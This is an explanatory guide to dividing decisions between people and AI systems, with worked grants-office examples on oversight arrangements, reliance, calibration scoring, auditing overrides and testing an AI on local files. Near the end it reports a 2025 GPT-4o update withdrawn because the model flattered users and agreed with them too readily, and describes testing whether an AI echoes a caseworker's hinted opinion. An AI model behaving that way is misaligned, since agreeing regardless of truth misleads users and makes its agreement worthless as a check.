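# Understanding the limits of human and AI judgement in AI-supported decisions

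## How people and AI share a decision

An AI-supported decision is one that a person or organisation makes using an AI system's output, which may be a score, a ranking, a summary, a recommendation or a completed action that somebody can still reverse. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious patch, or a minister reads a briefing that an official drafted with a chatbot. People and AI systems both make mistakes, often in different cases, so the result depends on the skill of each and on whether the person can tell which to believe.

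Advice from AI is now common. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of US workers said in the summer of 2026 that they used AI for their work at least once a month. Ordinary subscribers can now also use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents as completing tasks on a user's computer proactively. AI is improving fast at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but it still trails people on some tasks that call for judgement, according to tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

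An invented grants office has 1,000 claims to pay or refuse. Caseworkers deciding alone get 800 right, and an AI system deciding the same claims alone gets 850 right. Counting right decisions requires a *ground truth*, the correct answer against which someone can later score a decision. In this example, it comes from auditors who reopened every file with all the time and documents they wanted, and whose findings are assumed to be correct. A biopsy can provide the ground truth when a radiologist suspects cancer. A museum deciding which of two paintings to buy has no equivalent, and many decisions made by boards and ministers are more like the museum's than the radiologist's.

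### The four steps of a decision

The work of making a decision can be divided between an AI and a caseworker more finely than into advising and deciding. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. At the grants office, acquiring information means fetching the claim form and the tax record, and analysing it means working out whether the household's income falls below the limit. A person or a machine then chooses to pay or refuse, and a person or a machine sends the money or the letter.

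Designers can automate each step to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may gather all the information itself but leave the choice to a person. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed judging each level first by its effect on human performance, then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They put human performance first because automation changes the work left to people and can add coordination tasks.

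An AI can strongly influence a decision without making the final choice. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an essay by the company executive Tony Bader, gives the everyday business examples of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who sees suppliers in ranked order. Both approve the final choice, but the recruiter cannot approve a candidate the software left off the list, and few people will read to the bottom of a ranking when the deadline is close.

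The "la Caixa" Foundation, a research funder in Barcelona, has piloted an algorithm that picks out immature biomedical proposals before expert review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, 2024) explains the pilot from inside the foundation. According to a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications in one year's round. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of those and rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, and 34 won funding.

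The reviewers reversed 38% of the system's flags, so they were clearly not accepting its suggestions automatically. The system still influenced the process, because its flags determined which applicants had to pass an extra check that the other 592 did not face. The round also doesn't show whether the 76 rejections were correct, because no specialist read those proposals. If those proposals were as good as the rest, of which 34 out of 638 (about 5%) won funding, about four of them would have been funded. The foundation is counting on the true number being closer to zero. That may well be right, but the procedure produces no evidence either way.

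A stricter division of labour would forbid the machine to remove anyone. In *AllotNet* (2026), a design for distributing humanitarian aid that its developers validated on a synthetic population, the system ranks households and queues them for human review, and only a person may reject one. No household is therefore rejected without a person seeing its case. But the ranking still has considerable power, because if the aid runs out before reviewers reach the end of the queue, a household's place in the queue determines whether it gets any. Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* ruling that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) briefly notes.

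### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Once the AI has produced its output, a useful test is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. At a grants office, for example, every payment waits for a caseworker's signature. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in, so payments go out at six each evening unless a caseworker stops one. With a *human out of the loop*, the AI decides individual cases, and people only set the rules or audit decisions afterwards. Payments go out immediately, and a team reviews the previous month's files.

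Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. With a person in the loop, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. With a person on the loop, it goes ahead unless a human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The difference is easy to miss on older scales of automation, which place the two arrangements at neighbouring levels. If a caseworker who reviews payments is off sick, no payments go out under the first arrangement, while every payment the computer suggests goes out under the second.

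Terms such as "on the loop" have no settled meaning in the literature. Baum and Laux count a weekly audit as a delayed form of being on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. "Out of the loop" is the better name for both arrangements when nobody can stop an individual decision before it takes effect. The arrangement can also vary within a single system. For example, a driver may have to confirm each lane change while the car picks its own route.

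None of the three positions guarantees that the person does any good. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes control in the loop as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. Monitoring on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades, and review from above the loop scales well but catches harm to individuals late. A caseworker who clicks "approve" a thousand times without reading is still in the loop, but Baum and Laux point out that such a person oversees nothing. They add that someone on the loop with the preparation and means to intervene may protect claimants better, which is roughly what the EU's AI Act means by *effective* oversight.

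Agents make human approval harder to maintain as a safeguard. A risk score is a single output that a person can weigh, whereas an agent plans, calls other software, edits files and reports back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents do all this faster than their users can meaningfully review. Users also have to police the agent while getting work done with it, and policing it consists largely of granting one permission after another. This is a position paper, but it is hard to dispute that agents give people more to approve.

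### Following advice and rejecting it

Suppose the grants office shows its caseworkers the AI's recommendation on each claim. A caseworker can accept the recommendation or *override* it by deciding differently. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, as when the AI recommends refusing an eligible claimant and the caseworker refuses. *Under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. For example, the AI correctly finds that a claimant's income is above the limit, but the caseworker pays anyway. *Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. This requires caseworkers to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and general trust or suspicion of the AI will not achieve that.

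These terms describe what happened to the advice, while *automation bias* and *algorithm aversion* describe tendencies in the person. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. A person may either act on wrong advice or miss a problem the system did not flag, as when a caseworker overlooks a forged payslip because the automatic fraud check found nothing. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. A caseworker who remembers one notorious refusal and has overruled every refusal since shows algorithm aversion if the system's record on refusals is better than the caseworker's own.

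A single mistake is poor evidence that a person is biased toward or against the system. Someone who sensibly follows a system that is right on 85% of claims will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. That person has over-relied on the system for those claims without being biased.

Choosing well between one's own view and an AI's takes *metacognition*, which means judging one's own thinking, including how likely one is to be right. A caseworker uses it when they notice they are guessing about a farmer's income and fetch a colleague. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated caseworker marks 100 files "90% sure", about 90 of those decisions should be right. If auditors uphold only 75, the caseworker is overconfident. An AI that attaches probabilities to its recommendations can be judged in the same way.

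The office hopes for *complementarity*, which means that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Here that requires at least 851 correct decisions, since 840 would be better than the caseworkers alone but worse than the AI alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, note that researchers have rarely observed this result, and trace the potential for it to differences in information and capability between the person and the AI. The caseworker may have *contextual information*, facts about a case that the AI does not have, such as a telephone call in which the claimant mentioned losing a job last week. Their capabilities may also differ when both have the same file. The AI may add up forty pages of bank statements without error, while the caseworker sees at once that a letter makes no sense.

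### What a decision-maker has to know

The caseworkers need to know four things that affect whether the grants office can get past 850: how accurate they are, how accurate the AI is, where the two differ, and what they do when they disagree with it.

The caseworkers decide 800 claims correctly and the AI decides 850, so letting the AI decide every claim would add 50 correct decisions. Whether anything better is possible depends on how much their errors overlap, which these totals don't show. The caseworkers could be wrong on all 150 claims that the AI gets wrong, or the two could never err on the same claim.

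| Out of 1,000 claims | All the AI's errors shared by caseworkers | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 650 |
| Only the AI right | 50 | 200 |
| Only the caseworkers right | 0 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 150 | 0 |
| Disagreements | 50 | 350 |
| Correct if every disagreement goes to whichever is right | 850 | 1,000 |

In the left-hand column, the caseworkers have nothing to add to the AI's decisions, however conscientious they are. In the right-hand column, they are right about every claim the AI gets wrong. A real office will fall somewhere between the two. Because each claim has only two possible outcomes, this office can learn a good deal about where it falls by counting how often the caseworkers and the AI disagree, even before any files are audited. If they rarely disagree, combining their decisions can gain little, even if both are often wrong.

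Fourth, caseworkers need to know how to act when they disagree with the AI. If they always yield to it, they will score 850, and if they never yield, they will score 800. If they toss a coin over each disagreement, they will score about 825 on average, in either column. To reach 900, they must keep their own judgement on the right claims and accept the AI's on the others, and they can't tell which claims those are from the two accuracy figures alone.

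### The person at the screen and the person upstairs

The caseworker sees the claim, the recommendation and any conflict between them, but the head of the office sees only a report that 1,000 claims have been decided and perhaps a summary of the hard ones. Many leaders encounter AI mainly in this second-hand way. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that more than two thirds use AI regularly but that use averages only 1.5 hours a week. Lazer and colleagues found that 74% of US workers with a graduate degree, the sort of people who write briefings for executives, say they use AI for work at least monthly. These are self-reports from two different populations, and they don't show how much of any particular briefing came from a model, but they make it unsafe for a leader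 to assume that none of it did.

The caseworker has to judge whom to believe on the claim at hand. The head of the office has no file to look at, so cannot make that judgement and instead needs to know which of the four steps the AI performed and how the staff behave towards it. The World Economic Forum essay advises leaders to find out what the system ranked, filtered, summarised or presented as the default, as well as who signed the decision. It adds that human oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from a recommendation, and the leader usually sets that rule.

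Someone who must act before a process can continue is part of that process, and Baum and Laux think the person may therefore lose the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest adding a second, independent overseer higher up to look at patterns across many decisions. If caseworkers must approve every claim, a head of office learns little by asking whether they approved each one. It is more informative to ask how many recommendations the caseworkers overrode last month and how many of those overrides the auditors upheld.

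## Finding the limits of your own judgement

The grants office knows that its caseworkers, deciding alone, get 800 of 1,000 claims right. But a caseworker with a file open needs to know whether this is the sort of claim they get wrong. Most people judge this by how sure they feel, which is a poor method even for experts. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

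A written record avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of themselves.

### Keeping the record

The caseworker reads the file and, before opening the AI's recommendation, writes down an answer and a confidence level, such as "refuse, 80%". Because there are only two possible answers, confidence runs from 50% (a guess) to 100%, so anyone who feels 40% sure of refusing should write "pay, 60%". The entry also needs the type of claim and any fact the caseworker knows that isn't in the file. The caseworker then reads the recommendation and decides, adding a line of explanation if the decision differs from it. When the auditors' findings arrive, somebody scores the entries.

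People need to record how confident they are in their own judgement before they read an AI's recommendation, because the confidence the AI expresses influences theirs. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it. A confidence rating written down after reading the recommendation therefore partly reflects how confident the AI sounded.

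Few offices can do this for every claim, but every tenth claim is enough if the caseworker doesn't choose which ones. People tend to leave out the claims they found boring, and they may be careless with those.

### Scoring confidence

The *Brier score* measures how close stated confidence came to what happened. Each decision counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average, over all the decisions, of the squared difference between that number and the confidence written as a fraction. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better.

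Suppose a caseworker makes ten decisions at 90% confidence and gets seven right. Each right decision adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, which averages to a score of 0.25. Had the caseworker written 70% on the same ten decisions, each right one would have added 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49, for a total of 2.10 and a better score of 0.21. Writing 50% every time would also have scored 0.25, so the caseworker's 90% figures were no more useful than that, although most of the decisions were right.

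A person who states confidence *p* and is right a fraction *q* of the time scores (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Here the score is 0.04 + 0.21. The 0.04 is the penalty for overconfidence. It disappears only when *p* equals *q*, so nobody can expect to gain by stating a confidence they don't hold. The caseworker can reduce the 0.21 only by getting more claims right or by learning to tell safe claims from doubtful ones.

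Ten judgements are too few to show that someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated person who is 90% confident in each of ten judgements will get seven or fewer right about one time in fourteen. If they got only seventy right out of a hundred, that would be hard to attribute to bad luck.

A good overall result can also hide a weakness. If the caseworkers write 80% on all 1,000 claims and get 800 right, their calibration looks perfect and they score 0.16. But sorting the claims by type might show that they were right on 475 of 500 claims from salaried people and only 325 of 500 from the self-employed. Writing 95% for the first group and 65% for the second would have lowered their score to about 0.14, and, more usefully, the office would have known which claims it needed help with.

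| Right decisions | Salaried (500) | Self-employed (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 475 | 325 | 800 |
| AI alone, if equally good at both types | 425 | 425 | 850 |
| Caseworkers take salaried, AI takes self-employed | 475 | 425 | 900 |
| AI alone, if it also struggles with the self-employed | 475 | 375 | 850 |
| Caseworkers take salaried, AI takes self-employed | 475 | 375 | 850 |

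If the AI is equally good at both types of claim, the office reaches 900 simply because the caseworkers know which claims they are bad at. If the AI also finds self-employed claims hard, dividing the work this way is no better than letting the AI decide everything. The caseworkers' records can't show which is true, because they don't cover the AI's mistakes.

### How using AI affects self-assessment

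Once the AI is helping, a caseworker also has to judge how good the joint work is. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people do this, using 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. In the first of two studies, 246 people solved the problems with ChatGPT and had to consult it at least once on each. They scored 13.0 on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had worked without AI, but they thought they had scored 16.5.

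Judging by the second study, this result doesn't show that AI makes its users overconfident, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The second study had 452 participants, some with ChatGPT and some without, and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment. The AI users scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while those without AI scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points, so AI raised performance but left the error about the same. The first study had suggested a larger bias among AI users, but it compared them with other researchers' participants, so the second study, which had its own comparison group, is better evidence.

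Participants' confidence in an individual answer was also a poor guide to whether it was right. In the second study, AI users' confidence averaged 86 out of 100 on the answers they got right and 83 on those they got wrong. A typical user had about a 62% chance of being more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one, compared with 61% without AI and 50% by pure chance. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI highly overestimated themselves slightly more, so knowing how the systems work does not seem to protect against this. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from a research institute in Helsinki, most users prompted ChatGPT only once per question, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

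People can also underestimate their own performance. The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated their scores on a six-question final test, by 0.9 of a question in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group that had AI and no further support. The differences between the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. A caseworker therefore can't rely on a standard correction from the literature, such as subtracting four points, and has to use their own record to find both the size and the direction of their error.

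People also misjudge how often they turn to AI and how much time it saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text. One group, asked in advance whether they would rather work alone or with AI, chose AI for 33% of the tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot directly below the answer box and used it on 47%. In the second experiment, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted their time without AI well (99 seconds, against an actual 93.7), but they expected to take 43.3 seconds with AI and took 86.2. They spent much of that time writing the prompt.

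These are differences between groups, so they don't show that any particular person was wrong, and a preference stated in advance is not quite a prediction. The tasks were also very short. On the harder tasks in a companion study, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), AI did save about 26 seconds, and it might save hours on forty pages of bank statements. But a little practice did not correct the misjudgement. In the third experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. An office that wants to know how much its staff use AI, and whether it saves time, should check the system's logs and time the work.

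Seniority doesn't seem to help. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to forecast it a month ahead. Half could then question ChatGPT, while the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. One company's shares are weak evidence about forecasting in general, since a steep enough rise would have made the optimistic forecasts more accurate. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because Nvidia's later price could not have justified it at the time.

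### Auditing overrides

The caseworker can also use the record to check whether overruling the AI helps. When a claim can only be paid or refused, each override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right.

Suppose the caseworkers follow the AI on all but 120 claims, and the auditors uphold 54 of those overrides. The AI alone would have got 850 claims right. The caseworkers corrected 54 of its errors but introduced 66 new ones, so they got 838 right. That is better than the 800 they get right alone, and they may well feel that their vigilance paid off, but the office would have got 12 more claims right if they had followed the AI every time.

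*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found the same pattern among bail judges in a large US city. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation when deciding whether to release each defendant before trial. Their only legal aim was to release most people while keeping down *misconduct*, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

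Lenient judges will see more misconduct among the defendants they release than equally skilled strict judges will. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky.

That comparison needs an outcome for everyone the algorithm would have released, but a defendant whom the judge detained had no chance to miss a court date. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. The researchers could therefore use the results of judges who released nearly everybody below a given risk score to estimate how all such defendants would have behaved if released. Where no judge released quite everybody, they drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended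 it to a release rate of 100%.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than random release would have done, though that figure is very uncertain. Misconduct among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everyone, so the judges were, if anything, detaining defendants who were less likely to commit misconduct.

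The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They did not override it less often than the weaker judges, and years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict who they were. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so the difference probably lay in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant news. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges barely changed theirs.

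The study's "high-skill" group included every judge whose estimated probability of trailing the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did trail it. The findings about this group's habits are therefore only suggestive. The finding that 90% of judges trailed the algorithm is much firmer. It held when the researchers counted only violent crimes or weighted offences by their social cost, which makes it hard to argue that the judges were simply pursuing a different version of public safety.

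The grants office can apply the idea by sorting its 120 overrides by reason. Suppose that in 40 of them the caseworker had contextual information, such as a telephone call about a lost job, and 30 of those were right. In the other 80, the caseworker had only read the same file differently, and 24 were right. If caseworkers had made only the first kind of override, the office would have got 850 + 30 − 10 = 870 claims right, more than either the caseworkers or the AI alone. Because the office found this rule by looking at the results, it should test it on a new batch of claims before telling anyone to stop overriding.

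Ranking individuals requires even more caution. Angelova and colleagues had hundreds of cases per judge on average, but still considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show reliably how that judge performed. A caseworker with a dozen overrides can learn almost nothing from their success rate, though they may learn something from rereading the files.

### When feedback is late, partial or missing

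Bail is an example of partial feedback, where the result can be observed after only one of the two possible decisions. If the researchers had not had near-random assignment, and had assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, they could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Results are missing in the same way for the la Caixa Foundation's 76 unread rejections.

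Appeals alone don't show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose the grants office, in a year without a full audit, refuses 300 claims, 30 claimants appeal and 12 win. The error rate is 4% if all the refusals that nobody appealed were right, and 94% if they were all wrong. People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, since they may have stronger cases or just more time. Reopening 50 of the other 270 files at random would give the office a much better estimate of its error rate than appeals do, and it should do the same for claims it paid. Some results can't be recovered from a file, such as how a rejected job applicant would have performed. The organisation would then have to accept a few borderline cases at random and see how they turn out, if it can do so fairly and safely.

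When the results of a decision will take years to arrive, the decision-maker can score forecasts that the decision rests on in the meantime. A minister who approves a training scheme may wait five years to learn whether it raised employment, but can write down today "70% that 2,000 people enrol by March". A few dozen such forecasts will show whether the events the minister gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Even accurate enrolment forecasts don't establish that the scheme works, since people may enrol in large numbers and learn nothing. Writing forecasts down also makes it harder for the minister to claim afterwards to have had doubts all along.

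For some decisions, nobody ever finds out whether the choice was right. The museum choosing between two paintings can still score its forecasts of visitor numbers and restoration costs, and test whether its judgement is consistent. At the grants office, a manager could put old files back into a caseworker's pile a few months later, with the names changed. If the caseworker pays a claim in March and refuses the same claim in September, one of the two decisions is wrong, and the manager can count the error without knowing which. If a fifth of the repeated claims come out differently, at least a tenth of all the decisions on them must be wrong. The true share may be higher, because this test misses mistakes that the caseworker makes both times.

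## Finding where an AI system fails

The AI's overall score of 850 doesn't show whether it also does badly on the self-employed claims that the caseworkers find hard, so the grants office has to find out which claims the AI gets wrong. A manager with no technical training can commission this work, since most of it is choosing files, hiding the answers and counting.

### What a published score leaves out

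A vendor's accuracy figure is an average over the cases the vendor tested. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of salaried claims and 75% of self-employed ones. If nine out of ten test claims were salaried, the vendor could truthfully advertise 93% accuracy. At the grants office, where half the claims come from self-employed people, the same AI would be right 85% of the time.

The share of a system's flags that are correct also depends on how common the thing it looks for is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example from breast screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, it flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't, so only about 7% of the flagged women have cancer. If 20% of the women screened had cancer, about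 two thirds of the flags would be correct. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The mammogram gives the right result for about 90% of the 1,000 women, but telling every woman she was healthy would be right for 99%. Similarly, a fraud check that worked well in an office with a lot of fraud may mostly flag honest people in an office with little.

Another problem with public benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models, is that a score depends on both the model and the software around it. That software can determine what the model sees and which tools it has. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a well-known benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. An office that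 buys the model inside a third company's claims software can't assume that either score applies.

Developers also revise their figures. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) fell from 4.2% to 2% on the day of the launch. The reported rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. That may well be true, but a buyer who read the post before the change would have seen an error rate for Astra about twice as high as a buyer who read it afterwards, and neither rate concerned grant claims.

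### Testing the system on the office's own files

The office needs past claims for which it knows the correct answer. Someone other than the vendor should draw them at random from recent files, including routine claims, and check that the vendor never had them for training. Each file should contain only what was in it on the day of the decision, because a later appeal letter would reveal the answer. The AI should then process the claims using the same software and instructions that the staff will use.

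The office has to score the AI against the auditors' findings, not the caseworkers' original decisions. The caseworkers are right on 80% of claims, so if their decisions were the standard, an AI that made no mistakes would score only 80%, while one that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

A test on 200 claims gives a rough estimate of the AI's overall accuracy. If the AI gets 85% of them right, its true accuracy is probably within about five percentage points of that, and with 1,000 claims the margin shrinks to about two. But the office mainly wants to know where the errors are, so it should sort them by type of claim and by group of claimant, such as older people or people who filled in the form in a second language. It should also count wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because a wrong refusal may leave a family without rent money.

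The office needs to check extra claims from small groups. An AI that is right on 75% of self-employed claims will get 17 or more right out of 20 more than one time in five, which would make the office think it was at least 85% accurate on them. Out of 100 such claims, the same AI will get 85 or more right only about one time in a hundred. The office can add these extra claims to its sample as long as it gives them less weight in the overall accuracy figure. If it looks at twenty groups, it will probably find one that looks bad by chance, and checking a fresh batch of claims from that group will usually show whether the problem is real.

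When an AI system errs mostly in one direction, the cause is often its training data. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool that is trained on data from a dengue fever outbreak and may later diagnose dengue in people with colds. They built such a tool and another trained on a balanced mix of diseases, then asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with advice from each. People were worse at judging when to rely on the tool trained on the outbreak data. The study was small, and its patients and training data were artificial, but the office can easily check for the same fault. If the vendor trained the AI on claims from a year with unusually high fraud, wrong refusals may outnumber wrong payments.

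### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Many systems attach a confidence level to each recommendation. To find out how reliable these levels are, the office sorts the 1,000 test claims by confidence level and counts the right answers at each level.

| AI's label | Claims | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| Unsure | 400 | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

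The claims labelled "unsure" make up 40% of the total but contain 80% of the errors, so the label is useful for deciding which claims a person should see. The other 30 errors are among the 600 claims labelled "confident", and a caseworker can't use the label to tell them from the 570 correct recommendations. If the software had printed "99%" beside each of those 600 claims instead of "confident", staff would have expected only six errors.

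The same label can also indicate different levels of accuracy for different claimants. Suppose this is the AI that struggles with the self-employed. Of the 600 confident claims, 450 are salaried, with 10 errors, and 150 are self-employed, with 20 errors. "Confident" then means about 98% accuracy for salaried claims and 87% for self-employed ones. A caseworker who has learned to expect 95% will underestimate the AI's accuracy on salaried claims and overestimate it on self-employed ones.

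It's worth asking the vendor where the confidence level comes from. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words or parts of words. The software can report the probability the model gave its chosen answer, or it can prompt the model to state how sure it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found the stated figures less accurate than the internal probabilities.

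They also measured how informative the internal probabilities were in three models released between 2022 and 2024. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% of the time for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions, and 78% of the time for GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions. The equivalent figure for the grants office's two labels is 74%, counting ties as half. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 still tended to be overconfident, while GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident, so no single correction would have suited all three. The office's own table shows how well calibrated a 2026 model is on grant claims, which can't be established from results for models this old.

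The same count works for any other sign that people take for confidence. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing a disagreement did not change what people did. In another system, agreement might be a sign that the AI is more likely to be right. An office can find out by sorting its test claims by whether the parts agree and comparing how often the AI is right in each group.

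### Asking the same question in other words

A recommendation should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. The office can take 100 of its test claims and run them again with the documents in a different order, the instruction reworded and the claimant's name replaced. It should also rerun them unchanged, because some systems give varying answers to identical questions. If 4 recommendations change on a plain repeat and 15 change after rewording, the rewording probably caused most of the 15 changes. Each change reveals an error that the office can count without an auditor, as with the repeated claims in a caseworker's pile.

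Caseworkers will often type their opinion along with the question, so the office tests separately whether that opinion changes the AI's recommendation. It runs each claim twice, adding "I think we should pay this" the first time and "I think we should refuse this" the second. If the recommendation follows the hint on 30 claims out of 100, the AI will agree with the caseworkers on those 30 whether they are right or wrong, so its agreement is worthless as a check. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

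### Why people mispredict an AI's failures

This testing is needed even when staff use the AI every day, because people tend to judge an AI as they would judge a colleague. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add up, so nobody checks a colleague's addition after seeing them do calculus. That inference can fail with an AI, which may do the hard task and still get the easy one wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not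 change people's expectations about the other. The changes that did occur were regular enough for a small language model to predict. It predicted that people would change their minds more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

Some of the resulting expectations were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out who was playing in which position after several players in a football match swapped places. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle about the same three players, but it got that one wrong. In another case, it solved a problem about income and saving, then failed at basic arithmetic.

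A more capable model may therefore do worse in practice, as Vafa and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as the first on every question. Users will soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. If they conclude that the second is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, it will get a third of them wrong.

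It is less certain whether real models behave like this. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched what each could do. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when they assumed a user who relies on an AI whenever it is more likely right than wrong. It came last when the assumed user insists on 99% confidence, but its score of 0.379 was very close to the best model's 0.392. The scores used predicted beliefs instead of real people's, and each belief was based on a single earlier answer. A caseworker sees hundreds of answers and may learn more from them, but only if someone reports which ones were wrong.

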